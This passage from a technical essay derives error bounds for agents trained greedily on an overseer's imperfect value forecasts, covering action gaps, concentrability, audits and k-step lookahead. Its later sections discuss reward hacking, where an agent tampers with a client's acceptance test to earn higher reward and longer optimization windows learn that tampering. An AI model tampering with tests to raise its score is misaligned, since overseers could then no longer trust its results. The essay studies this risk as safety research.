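Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved both the state version and the action version of the limit. At the time, most theory assumed that a program stored a separate value for every state in a table. Large problems needed approximations such as neural networks, and it was unclear whether a small approximation error could lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. Singh and Yee showed that it could not, bringing to machine learning a result from Dimitri Bertsekas's 1987 book on dynamic programming,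 the branch of mathematics that solves such tasks by working backward from later values. Their limit is tighter than Bertsekas's by a factor of $\gamma$. Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis derived the same result independently in a 1996 book, as Rawat notes. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, extend it to agents that account for risk as well as the average return.

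Singh and Yee's proof makes the argument above in a different order, starting from the state with the largest loss and comparing the optimal action there with the greedy one. They also show that if errors in the immediate reward are at most $\alpha$, the limit becomes $(2\gamma\varepsilon + 2\alpha)/(1-\gamma)$. This applies to an overseer who has to estimate the immediate reward too, perhaps because the environment doesn't measure it.

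The state version assumes that the agent's reward averages the forecasts correctly over the states an action can lead to. Overseers who rate actions directly have to guess where each action leads, and can get that wrong even when they know every state's value. In the software task, an overseer might wrongly believe that reworking leads straight to Third. Third is worth 2 under the quick-finish habit, so this overseer would rate reworking at 2 when it is worth 3. The safer limit for overseers who rate actions is therefore $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, with $\varepsilon$ measured on the ratings.

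### A two-state task that reaches the limit

No better limit is possible without further assumptions. Consider a task with two states, A and B. At A, staying costs $2\gamma\varepsilon$ per step, and leaving for B costs nothing. Nothing further happens at B. The best policy leaves at once, so both states are really worth 0. The overseer overrates A by $\varepsilon$ and underrates B by $\varepsilon$. The agent compares

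$$\text{stay: } -2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon = -\gamma\varepsilon, \qquad \text{leave: } 0 + \gamma(-\varepsilon) = -\gamma\varepsilon.$$

The two actions tie. An agent that always stays loses $2\gamma\varepsilon$ at every step, for a discounted total of $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the agent loses 1.9 per step by staying, both actions have a rating of −0.95, and the total loss is 38. The result doesn't really depend on an unlucky tie-break, because if staying loses slightly less than 1.9 per step, the agent strictly prefers to stay and loses slightly less than 38 in total.

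*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer, 2012) uses a more general version of this task to show that a larger limit, for many rounds of forecasting and improvement, is also exact. In Scherrer's version, the overseer gets A right and underrates B by $2\varepsilon$. Adding $\varepsilon$ to both forecasts gives the version here. The agent's choice doesn't change, because in a task that never ends, adding a constant to every state's forecast raises the agent's estimate of every action by the same amount.

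Scherrer therefore measures error by its span, the largest error minus the smallest, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. For a single greedy step, the limit becomes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the span. Suppose an overseer's forecasts are all between 4 and 6 too high, and $\gamma = 0.95$. The largest error is 6, so Singh and Yee's limit is 228. The span is only 2, so Scherrer's limit is 38. An overseer who overestimates every state by a similar amount is much better than the size of the errors suggests.

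### Doing worse than the overseer

These limits compare the agent with the best possible policy and assume that the overseer is trying to forecast optimal values. An overseer may instead forecast the results of a familiar way of working. In the software task, the overseer with the quick-finish habit correctly rates redesigning at 2 under that habit, but the optimal value of redesigning is 10. The error relative to the optimum is therefore 8, which makes the limit of $2H\varepsilon$ equal to 48, although nobody can earn more than 10 in this task.

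A more useful comparison for such an overseer is with the base policy $\pi$. Suppose the forecasts are within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^\pi$. The chain of inequalities for one decision still works if $a$ is the action the base policy would have taken, and it ends in

$$Q^\pi(s,b) \ge V^\pi(s) - 2\varepsilon.$$

So the agent's action never has an advantage below $-2\varepsilon$. By the performance difference lemma, the agent's gain over the base policy is the effective horizon times its average advantage, and therefore

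$$V^{\hat\pi}(s) - V^\pi(s) \ge -\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

or $-2H\varepsilon$ over $H$ undiscounted steps. With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the policy improvement theorem again. With any larger error, the agent can end up below the overseer it was supposed to improve on.

With the original numbers for the software task, errors of at most 0.6 can't make the agent earn less than the overseer's 3. The only route from Start that pays less ends in a quick finish at Third, and such errors can't make a quick finish, worth 2, look better than a thorough one, worth 10. But suppose the client pays only 2 for the first version. The overseer's habit of reworking is still worth 3, so it is the better choice. If the overseer rates delivering at 2.6 and reworking at 2.4, the agent delivers and earns 2. The overseer would have earned 3, and so would an agent trained to imitate the overseer, since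 neither acts on the forecasts.

The lemma also shows when the agent comes out ahead despite the errors. Its action is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best one by the base policy's own action values, so

$$V^{\hat\pi}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\hat\pi}}\Big[\max_a A^\pi(s,a) - 2\varepsilon\Big],$$

where $d_{\hat\pi}$ is the distribution of states the agent visits. The agent is sure to gain if the best available improvement, averaged over those states, is more than $2\varepsilon$. A mediocre overseer leaves plenty to improve and can afford some sloppy ratings. An overseer who already works almost perfectly leaves next to nothing, and then ratings with even modest errors can easily make the agent worse.

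Imperfect training adds to the loss. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* add $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ to Singh and Yee's limit if the rating of the agent's action is within $\delta$ of the highest rating. In the comparison with the base policy, the possible loss per step also grows, to $2\varepsilon + \delta$.

A greedy step picks the highest-rated action even when its lead is small and the ratings are unreliable. Oren and colleagues propose treating the choice of a new policy as a decision under uncertainty. Their method starts by assuming that no action is better than any other, uses the estimated advantages as noisy evidence, and takes the current policy as a summary of what the agent has learned so far. The noisier the evidence, the closer each estimated advantage moves to zero.

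### How close real losses come to the limits

Even a small forecast error can make the limits uninformative. Rawat calculates that the factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 198 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is then 100. A forecast error of 1, which is 1 percent of that range, gives a limit of 198, more than any agent can lose. The action-value limit, $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, exceeds the largest possible return when $\varepsilon$ is more than 0.5. Lengthening the horizon doesn't change that threshold, so the guarantee is informative only if forecasts about the entire future are accurate to within half of one step's maximum reward.

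$\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any state, but learning algorithms usually minimize an average squared error. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025) makes this point in criticizing the use of these limits to justify value-based methods. Suppose an overseer is off by 0.1 in 999 states out of 1,000 and by 20 in the remaining one. The average error is about 0.12, but $\varepsilon$ is 20. If the 20 is an overestimate, training pushes the agent toward that state whenever the agent can reach it. An audit that samples typical situations would probably miss the problem.

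*Upper bounds on policy loss* describes Singh and Yee's limit as probably loose, and Rawat says it is not tight in general. Both descriptions are compatible with the two-state example. For every $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$, some task reaches the limit, but most tasks don't combine an overrated state, an underrated alternative and a mistake the agent can repeat forever.

By Mortensen and Talebi's theorem, guaranteeing a good policy for a risk-sensitive agent that learns from random samples takes $(2\gamma/(1-\gamma))^2$ times as many samples as guaranteeing equally good value estimates, apart from a logarithmic term. With $\gamma = 0.95$, that is 1,444 times as many. For agents that maximize only average return, they cite results in which both tasks take the same order of samples, because sharper proofs avoid the worst-case factor. I don't expect overseers to benefit in the same way, since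 sampling errors are random and shrink with more data, while a person who misjudges a kind of situation tends to misjudge it every time.

Calculating $\varepsilon$ requires knowing the optimal values, a problem that Singh and Yee credit Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird with pointing out. But we can check whether the forecasts agree with each other by comparing each state's forecast with the best total of immediate reward and discounted forecast for the next state. If $\rho$ is the largest gap across all states, a 1971 result by Evan Porteus implies $\varepsilon \le \rho/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent's loss is at most $2\gamma\rho/(1-\gamma)^2$. Petrik and Zilberstein (2010), in *Global Optimization for Value Function Approximation*, give a smaller limit, $2\rho/(1-\gamma)$, which they trace to Williams and Baird's *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions*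 (1994). With $\gamma = 0.95$, the two limits are $760\rho$ and $40\rho$.

Petrik and Zilberstein consider even the smaller limit often too cautious, because it doesn't depend on where the agent starts. They give an exact formula for the loss from a given start: the optimal value of the starting state minus its forecast, plus the discounted sum of the forecast minus the one-step comparison in each state the agent visits. In the software task, the habit's forecasts for Start, Second and Third are 3, 3 and 2, and the one-step comparisons give 4, 3 and 10. The agent visits only Start, where it delivers, so its loss is $(10 - 3) + (3 - 4) = 6$. This matches the difference between the 4 it earns and the 10 that was possible. The gap of 8 at Third doesn't count, because the agent never gets there.

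Errors can even help, as they did when an overseer who overrated all unfinished work led the agent to the 10.

### Loss of what?

All of these limits measure loss in the reward being forecast. An agent that delivers for a reward of 4 has a loss of 6 by these formulas, even if the only way to earn 10 was to tamper with the client's test. A low limit guarantees that the agent's score is close to the best possible score, regardless of how either score is earned.

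Singh and Yee give a different reason to be careful, which applies even when the reward is correct. Suppose an agent's only purpose is to reach a goal worth 1 that is 50 steps away, and $\gamma = 0.9$. At the start, reaching the goal is worth $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. An agent that never reaches it loses only that amount, so it satisfies almost any limit on its loss while failing completely at its task.

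## How accurate does the overseer have to be?

Over a task of $H$ steps, an agent that maximizes forecasts with error $\varepsilon$ can lose up to $2H\varepsilon$. To keep the loss below some amount $\Delta$ in the worst case, the overseer therefore needs

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\Delta}{2H}.$$

In a discounted task, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$. If the overseer forecasts optimal values, $\Delta$ is the agent's shortfall from the best policy. If the overseer forecasts the results of a familiar way of working, $\Delta$ is how far the agent can fall below those results.

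Suppose a task takes 100 steps and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that a forecast is a probability of success. If the designers will accept a success rate 5 percentage points below the best possible, $\varepsilon$ can be at most $0.05/200 = 0.00025$. The overseer must then forecast the chance of success after every action in every situation to within 0.025 percentage points.

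| Steps in the task | Largest forecast error for a loss of at most 0.05 | Past cases needed to estimate one probability that precisely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0025 | 40,000 |
| 100 | 0.00025 | 4 million |
| 1,000 | 0.000025 | 400 million |

The last column assumes a true probability of one half and a standard error equal to $\varepsilon$. No overseer can meet this requirement on a long task by keeping records, because nobody has 4 million past cases that resemble the 37th step of a particular software project.

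These numbers are for the worst case, though, in which the agent makes the most harmful mistake possible at every step. In most tasks the loss is smaller.

### The order of the ratings matters more than their level

A myopic agent only compares the ratings of actions available in the same state. Suppose an overseer overestimates every action's chance of success by 0.2, so it forecasts 0.80 and 0.75 for two actions whose true chances are 0.60 and 0.55. With a forecast error of $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a 100-step task, the upper bound on the agent's loss, $2H\varepsilon$, is 40, although the loss can't exceed 1. The actual loss is zero, because the agent still picks the better action every time.

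Let $e(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - Q(s,a)$ be the overseer's error on an action, counting overestimates as positive. If the agent takes $b$ when $a$ was really best, then $\hat Q(s,b) \ge \hat Q(s,a)$, and so

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) \;\le\; e(s,b) - e(s,a).$$

The loss on a decision is therefore at most the difference between two of the overseer's errors in the same state. If all its errors in a state lie between +0.18 and +0.21, a wrong choice loses at most 0.03, whereas the limit based on the largest error is 0.42.

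This helps because comparing is often easier than estimating. An engineer may have no idea whether a project will succeed but still be sure that it is better to test a release before it goes out than afterward. Whatever makes the project's future uncertain affects both forecasts equally and drops out of the comparison. In the worst case, the overseer's errors on different actions in the same state can now differ by at most $\Delta/H$, which is 0.0005 in the 100-step task. That is still strict, but it matters only where two actions are almost equally good.

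### Large action gaps forgive large errors

The action gap in a state is the difference in true value between the best action and the second best. If every forecast is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth and the gap is more than $2\varepsilon$, the best action always gets the highest forecast. For example, if two actions have success chances of 0.60 and 0.55 and errors are at most 0.02, the better action gets a forecast of at least 0.58 and the worse one at most 0.57. If every state in the 100-step task had a gap of 0.05, errors below 0.025 would never lead to a wrong choice. This limit is a hundred times looser than the requirement in the table.

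In the software task, the gaps under the overseer's habit are 1 at Start, 1 at Second and 8 at Third. An overseer whose forecasts are all within 0.49 of the true values therefore produces the same agent as a perfect one. The worst-case limit for an error of 0.49 is 2.94.

Farahmand generalized this result in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*. When the gap is tiny, the agent may well choose the wrong action, but it loses almost nothing by doing so. The largest losses come from gaps just under $2\varepsilon$, so the overall loss depends on how common those gaps are.

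Farahmand's condition is for tasks with two actions in each state. It requires constants $c > 0$ and $\zeta \ge 0$ such that, for every $t > 0$,

$$P\big(0 < g(s) \le t\big) \le c\,t^{\zeta},$$

where $g(s)$ is the gap between the optimal action values and the probability is over the states that the best policy visits. The larger $\zeta$ is, the rarer small gaps are. With $\zeta = 0$ and $c = 1$, the condition holds for every task and so says nothing. The condition leaves out exact ties because a wrong choice between equally good actions costs nothing.

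The bound follows quickly. A mistake costs at most $2\varepsilon$, and the agent can make one only where the gap is at most $2\varepsilon$, which is at most a share $c(2\varepsilon)^\zeta$ of states. On average, the cost per decision is at most

$$2\varepsilon \cdot c\,(2\varepsilon)^{\zeta} = c\,(2\varepsilon)^{1+\zeta}.$$

Over $H$ steps the limit is $H$ times this, as long as the new agent meets small gaps no more often than the best policy does. Farahmand's theorem includes an extra factor for when it meets them more often. The loss now shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{1+\zeta}$, which is faster than the error when $\zeta$ is positive.

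If $c = 1$ and $\zeta = 1$, at most 4 percent of states have a gap below 0.04, and at most 2 percent have one below 0.02. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the agent can go wrong in at most 4 percent of its decisions, losing at most 0.04 each time. The average loss is therefore at most 0.0016 per decision, compared with 0.04 in the worst case. Halving $\varepsilon$ lowers this bound to 0.0004. The total loss over 100 steps stays within 0.05 if $\varepsilon$ is at most about 0.011, which is 45 times looser than before. For 10 and 1,000 steps the limits are about 0.035 and 0.0035, so a task 100 times as long needs only 10 times the accuracy.

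Farahmand's example is a random walk along a chain of 500 states with a discount factor of 0.95, in which a planning algorithm repeatedly improved its estimates of the optimal action values. After $k$ rounds, the largest error had shrunk roughly in proportion to $\gamma^k$, and the loss of the greedy policy in proportion to $\gamma^{1.85k}$. Each time the error halved, the loss fell by a factor of about 3.6, compared with the factor of 2 guaranteed by the older theory. Large gaps may also partly explain why even noisy foresight could work well in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues.

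A small chain with two actions per state is much simpler than writing software, and a designer usually can't check in advance whether a task meets the gap condition. Gaps also depend on how finely the designer divides the task. Choosing the wrong action for one frame of a video game rarely matters much, because the player can correct it in the next frame. MONA works best with steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but dividing a decision into ten smaller ones tends to shrink the gaps and makes $H$ ten times larger. The overseer may therefore find small steps easier to understand but harder to rank correctly.

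The result also holds when the overseer forecasts how well each action will turn out if the agent then works in a familiar way. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) applies the same condition to the action values of the policy the agent is improving on, and the contribution of forecast error to its one-step bound again shrinks as $\varepsilon^{1+\zeta}$.

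They also argue that mistakes should be weighted by how much value the agent loses. Suppose one overseer misranks actions in 10 percent of decisions, where their values differ by 0.001, and another misranks actions in only 1 percent of decisions, where their values differ by 0.5. Over 100 steps, the agent loses 0.01 on average with the first overseer and 0.5 with the second. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues tested this on a chain of 200 states with a large reward near one end and a reward a tenth as large near the other. They limited the available policies so that the agent couldn't make the best choice in every state. Training that weighted each mistake by its action gap did significantly better than training that treated all mistakes alike.

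### Errors count in the states the new agent visits

An overseer can have an excellent record on past cases and still produce a poor agent. The reason is that the performance difference lemma counts only the states the new agent visits. Define the regret in a state as the true value of the best action minus the true value of the action the agent takes. Applied to the optimal policy, the lemma gives

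$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \hat\pi}\big[\text{regret}(s_t)\big].$$

To lose at most 0.05 over 100 steps, an agent must have an average regret of at most 0.0005 per decision. An agent that makes one mistake per task, with a regret of 0.05, exactly meets this limit.

Testers usually know the overseer's average performance on cases collected before the new agent existed. Let $\nu(s)$ be the share of test cases that come from state $s$, and let $d(s)$ be the share of its time that the new agent spends there. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

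$$C = \max_s \frac{d(s)}{\nu(s)}.$$

It converts a test average into a limit for the agent, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{d}[\text{regret}] = \sum_s \nu(s)\,\frac{d(s)}{\nu(s)}\,\text{regret}(s) \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\text{regret}].$$

For example, suppose emergency repairs to a live system make up 1 percent of the test cases. The overseer overrates quick releases, so the trained agent releases quickly, breaks the system, and spends 20 percent of its steps on emergency repairs. The ratio for these states is $0.20/0.01 = 20$. For everything else it is $0.80/0.99$, or about 0.81, so $C = 20$.

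Now suppose the overseer's top-rated action is 0.01 worse than the best one in an emergency and is the best one otherwise. The average regret on the test cases is 0.0001, which would mean a loss of 0.01 over 100 steps if the agent's average were the same. But the agent's average regret is 0.002, so it loses 0.2 over the task, four times what the designers agreed to accept. For the test average alone to guarantee a loss of at most 0.05, it would have to be below 0.000025.

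If the tests leave out a state that the agent visits, $C$ is infinite, and even a perfect test score puts no limit on the loss. Scherrer ranks several such coefficients in a comparison of schemes for repeated improvement. The most lenient one depends only on the states that the best policy visits, and for every task some choice of test states makes it finite. An overseer's testers don't know which states those are, but they can find out which states the trained agent visits. If a share $\beta$ of the test cases comes from the new agent's runs, then $\nu(s) \ge \beta\,d(s)$ in every state and $C$ is at most $1/\beta$. Drawing half of the cases from those runs therefore keeps $C$ at 2 or below.

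Alternatively, designers can limit how far the agent moves away from familiar states. Kakade and Langford consider a policy that follows the greedy choice with a small probability and otherwise follows the base policy. They show that the estimated advantages then only need to be accurate on average over the states the base policy visits. If the largest error among a state's available actions averages less than $\varepsilon/2$ over those states, the greedy choices come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable average advantage there. If the greedy choices' average advantage is positive, following them with a small enough probability improves on the base policy.

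However, the steps have to be very small. If rewards run from 0 to 1, values are scaled to the same range, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the average advantage is 0.1, their rule has the agent take the greedy action once in 4,000 decisions and guarantees a gain in value of 0.00125.

### Average errors

Older guarantees for repeated improvement depend on the largest error, but fitting methods minimize an average squared error. Munos argues in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (2003) that this limits the guarantees' practical use, and he derives bounds from squared errors averaged over a distribution of states instead. Szepesvari and Munos, in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, call it "both unrealistic and unnecessary" to demand good accuracy over the whole state space.

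Such limits still need a measure of how well the tests match the states that matter. *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, 2007) describes one such measure, a coefficient that Munos introduced. To compute it, testers divide the probability that an action leads to a state by that state's share of the tests, and take the largest ratio over all states and actions. The limit then uses the root-mean-square error times the square root of this coefficient in place of the largest error. Since the coefficient doesn't depend on any policy, testers could in principle compute it before training, but it can make the limit very loose. If the tests cover $N$ states evenly and the result of every action is certain, the coefficient equals $N$, the largest value possible with even coverage.

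Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, show that the largest ratio overstates the problem, and that what matters is the average of the squared ratio over the test distribution. For a single step, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives a result of the same kind:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d}[\text{regret}] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\!\left[\Big(\tfrac{d(s)}{\nu(s)}\Big)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\text{regret}(s)^2\big]}.$$

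In the emergency-repair example, the average squared ratio is $0.01 \times 20^2 + 0.99 \times 0.81^2$, or about 4.65, and its square root is about 2.16. The root-mean-square regret on the test cases is 0.001, so the agent's average regret is at most about $2.16 \times 0.001 = 0.00216$, close to the true 0.002. Using the square root of the largest ratio, about 4.5, would have given a limit of 0.0045.

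The difference grows with the number of states. Farahmand and colleagues describe a chain of 1,000 states, with tests spread evenly along it and a policy that drifts toward one end. As the policy concentrates on that end, the largest ratio approaches 1,000, while the root of the average squared ratio approaches about 32.

These averages have to cover the right actions as well as the right states. By the inequality for one decision, the regret in a state depends on the errors for the action the agent takes and for the best action. The old policy may rarely have taken either. The agent also tends to pick overrated actions, because it picks the action with the highest rating, so the average error over all actions understates the error on the ones it takes.

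### What to measure about an overseer

Some natural ways of grading an overseer are poor guides to the agent its forecasts will produce. Suppose half the decisions come from healthy projects and half from troubled ones, and each decision is between a careful action and a hasty one. Two overseers give these forecasts of success.

| Project | Action | True value | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
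| Healthy | careful | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Healthy | hasty | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Troubled | careful | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Troubled | hasty | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

Overseer A's forecasts have a correlation of 0.995 with the true values and are never off by more than 0.04. Overseer B's have a correlation of 0.05 and are off by about 0.4 on average. But A always ranks the hasty action first, so an agent trained on its forecasts loses 0.04 in value per decision, while an agent trained on B's forecasts never makes a mistake. A's overall correlation is high mostly because A can tell healthy projects from troubled ones, which doesn't help the agent because it can't choose which kind of project it is working on.

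Calibration has a similar weakness. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the actions rated at 0.7 go on to succeed. Half of the cases in these projects succeed on average, so an overseer who answered 0.5 for every action would be perfectly calibrated but would give the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. If the calibration data come from an earlier policy, they also cover the wrong states, and the forecasts refer to how that policy would finish the task.

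Ranking accuracy, the share of states where the overseer's top-rated action is the best one, is more informative. It still gives trivial and disastrous mistakes equal weight, so the regret of the top-rated action is a better measure. The new agent's loss is exactly this regret, averaged over the states the agent visits and multiplied by the number of steps.

Measuring regret takes an environment that can return to an earlier state. From that state, a tester tries the top-rated action and its alternatives, lets the base policy finish the task each time, and compares the average rewards. The training reward still has to ignore these outcomes, but an audit can use them. Because the audit uses the recorded reward, it will show regret when the overseer has correctly marked down an action that tampers with the client's acceptance test.

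Noise limits what such an audit can establish. When success and failure are about equally likely, about 800 runs of each of two policies give the difference in their success rates with a standard error of 0.025, which is roughly enough to notice that the agent has fallen 0.05 below the base policy. Estimating the average regret per decision with the equivalent precision, a standard error of 0.00025, takes about 8 million paired comparisons. Running the whole task is therefore a much more efficient way to find out whether the agent loses too much. Regret is more useful for finding which decisions cause the loss, since about 800 runs of each action from a single suspicious state are enough to detect a mistake that lowers the success rate by 0.05.

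## Does optimizing over several steps make up for a poor forecast?

The accuracy requirements are strict because the forecast has to cover everything that follows an action. Designers can instead let the agent experience some of the consequences and ask the overseer to forecast only the rest.

In k-step optimization, training credits each action with the next $k$ actual rewards and then adds the forecast for the state the agent has reached. From state $s_0$, the agent maximizes

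$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^k \hat V(s_k)\big].$$

With $k = 1$ this is the fully myopic agent, which gets one actual reward and a forecast. If $k$ covers the whole task, there is nothing left to forecast and the agent is doing ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues call the range in between M-step myopia. Their formula adds up $M+1$ rewards before the approval term, so $k = M+1$. (In their gridworld experiments, a horizon of 1 already means the myopic agent, so there the horizon is simply $k$.)

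In the software task, the overseer with the quick-finish habit forecasts 2 for Third. With $k = 2$, the agent at Start can get 4 by delivering now, 3 by reworking and patching, or 0 + 0 + 2 by reworking and redesigning, so it still delivers. With $k = 3$, the window includes the thorough finish, so the agent no longer uses the forecast for Third, which is as wrong as before, and takes the long route for 10.

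### The bound for k steps

Suppose the forecasts are within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal state values, and the agent plans $k$ steps, carries out the plan and then plans again. Score any plan by its $k$ rewards plus the optimal value of the state where it ends. The agent has to use the forecast in place of that optimal value, which changes a plan's score by at most $\gamma^k\varepsilon$. As with a single decision, the agent's plan can therefore be at most $2\gamma^k\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. After $k$ steps the agent is in the same position again, and any later loss counts for $\gamma^k$ of its size. If $L_{\max}$ is the largest loss from any state,

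$$L_{\max} \le 2\gamma^k\varepsilon + \gamma^k L_{\max}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L_{\max} \le \frac{2\gamma^k\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^k}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 38 at $k = 1$, 6.8 at $k = 5$, 3.0 at $k = 10$ and 1.1 at $k = 20$. Most of the drop from $k = 1$ to $k = 5$ comes from using a forecast once every five steps instead of at every step. Discounting explains only a little of it, since $\gamma^k$ falls only from 0.95 to 0.77.

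That second effect also holds without discounting. In a task of $H$ steps, the agent uses at most $\lceil H/k \rceil - 1$ forecasts and loses at most $2\varepsilon$ on each. In the 100-step task, the loss stays within the acceptable 0.05 if the forecast error is at most 0.00025 at $k = 1$, 0.0028 at $k = 10$, or 0.025 at $k = 50$, where the agent uses one forecast halfway through.

The discounted limit comes from *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018), a paper on training robots using estimates of how well an expert would do from each state. Earlier methods took a single greedy step using those estimates. The two-state task that reaches the one-step limit also reaches this one. If staying in the overrated state carries a penalty of 0.149 per step, an agent with $k = 10$ still stays, and its discounted losses total 2.98.

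### Finishing a plan or planning again

The proof works only if the agent finishes each plan before making another. Sun and colleagues meet this condition by assuming that a single policy is best for the $k$-step objective from every state. Many systems instead plan $k$ steps, take the first action and then plan again, an approach called model-predictive control.

For that case, *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) shows that planning $k$ steps and taking the first action is the same as taking a one-step greedy action over a better forecast, obtained by looking ahead $k-1$ steps from each state. Looking ahead shrinks the forecast error to $\gamma^{k-1}\varepsilon$, so the one-step bound becomes $2\gamma^k\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

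| $k$ | Largest loss if the agent finishes each plan | Largest loss if it plans again after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 31 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 24 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 14 |

The gap between the columns is real, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent has a finished document. Submitting it gives a reward of 0, and the task ends one step later. Polishing it gives a reward of −1.8 and changes nothing. The best policy submits at once, so every state has a true value of 0, but the overseer's forecast is 1 for a document that has just been submitted and −1 for every other state. With $k = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent scores each two-step plan by its rewards plus the discounted forecast for the final state. If it submits now, the plan ends one step after submission and scores −0.9025. If it polishes and then submits, the plan ends just after submission and scores −1.8 + 0.9025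 = −0.8975, so the agent polishes. If it then finishes its plan, it submits at the next step and has lost 1.8. If it replans after every step, it faces the same comparison each time and polishes forever, for a total discounted loss of 36.

Planning again can also be the better choice. Suppose the software task is changed so that delivering now gives a reward of 2.5. With $k = 2$, the best plan from Start is to rework and patch. An agent that finishes this plan gets 3. If the agent plans again at Second, the thorough finish is within its planning horizon, so it redesigns and gets 10.

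Neural network training usually uses yet another method, which credits each action with the next $k$ rewards the agent actually collects, plus the forecast for the state it then reaches. Those rewards depend on the agent's own later choices. With $k = 2$, the agent learns to redesign at Second, because the 10 arrives within two steps. But this changes the credit for reworking at Start to 0 + 0 plus the forecast of 2. Delivering gives a reward of 2.5, so the agent delivers and earns less than the overseer's 3, even though every forecast is exactly right for the overseer's habit. With exact forecasts, the policy improvement theorem rules out doing worse than the overseer at $k = 1$.

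Farquhar and colleagues warn about this kind of feedback. When the window is longer than one step, the agent's expected future behaviour affects what it learns to do now. They say the consequences are hard to predict but probably milder than those of optimizing over the whole task.

### When the extra steps pay

Sun and colleagues tested their method on simulated control problems. To get an imperfect forecast, they trained an expert, recorded its runs, fitted a value estimate to the recordings and gave the learner only that estimate. On four tasks with continuous movements, such as balancing a double pendulum, the agent needed a $k$ of about 20 to 30 percent of the task's length to perform well. With $k = 1$ it learned very little. They attribute this to the value estimate, since the expert's runs may have covered only a small part of the possible states.

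The result was less one-sided where the estimate was better. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, $k = 1$ did well on average, though its best runs were not as good as those with $k = 10$. On a 200-step version of Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing itself up, $k = 50$ and $k = 100$ clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning without the forecast. The agent got no reward in these tasks until it succeeded, so even a rough forecast gave it guidance that random trial and error did not.

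Short windows have the advantage that each action's credit contains the noise of only $k$ rewards, and Sun and colleagues found that results varied less between training runs. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) shows a similar trade-off in computing time, since deeper planning needs fewer rounds of improvement but more computation in each round.

Gradual training is also riskier with $k > 1$. With exact forecasts for the base policy, moving any part of the way toward the one-step greedy policy is an improvement. Efroni and colleagues prove that for longer windows, only the complete switch is guaranteed to be an improvement. In their tightrope example, someone who never climbs up earns nothing and someone confident gets across, but a mixture of the two may climb up, hesitate and fall. In the software task with its original payments, suppose the agent follows the three-step plan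 5 percent of the time in each state and the overseer's habit otherwise. When it redesigns, it nearly always goes on to a quick finish, so it earns 2.97 on average, compared with 3 for the habit. The mixture beats the habit only when the agent follows the plan more than 12.5 percent of the time.

### A longer window can earn less

The bound always falls as $k$ grows, but the agent's actual reward may fall too. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which the agent chooses once, between an upper and a lower path. The myopic agent takes the upper path and earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and earns −91.

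Optimizing over more steps can lead to a worse choice. For example, the rewards could be 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path, although the totals over all three steps are 91 for the upper path and −91 for the lower. Neither agent uses a forecast, which is equivalent to forecasting 0 for everything beyond its window. The one-step agent was lucky that the action with the higher immediate reward also had the higher total.

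With an accurate forecast of the final rewards, the agent would have gone up at any $k$. But a forecast that is accurate only for the overseer's habit doesn't prevent the problem. In the software task where delivering earns 2.5, if training credits the agent's own later choices, the agent earns 3 at $k = 1$, 2.5 at $k = 2$ and 10 at $k = 3$.

### What else falls inside the window

The added steps optimize measured reward, so if the 10 in the software task comes from tampering with the client's acceptance test, then with $k = 3$ the agent learns to tamper.

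The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes hacking in long tasks partly to rewards that depend only on the final state and leave the steps in between unconstrained. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that hacking may get worse over longer tasks, but leaves the question to future work.

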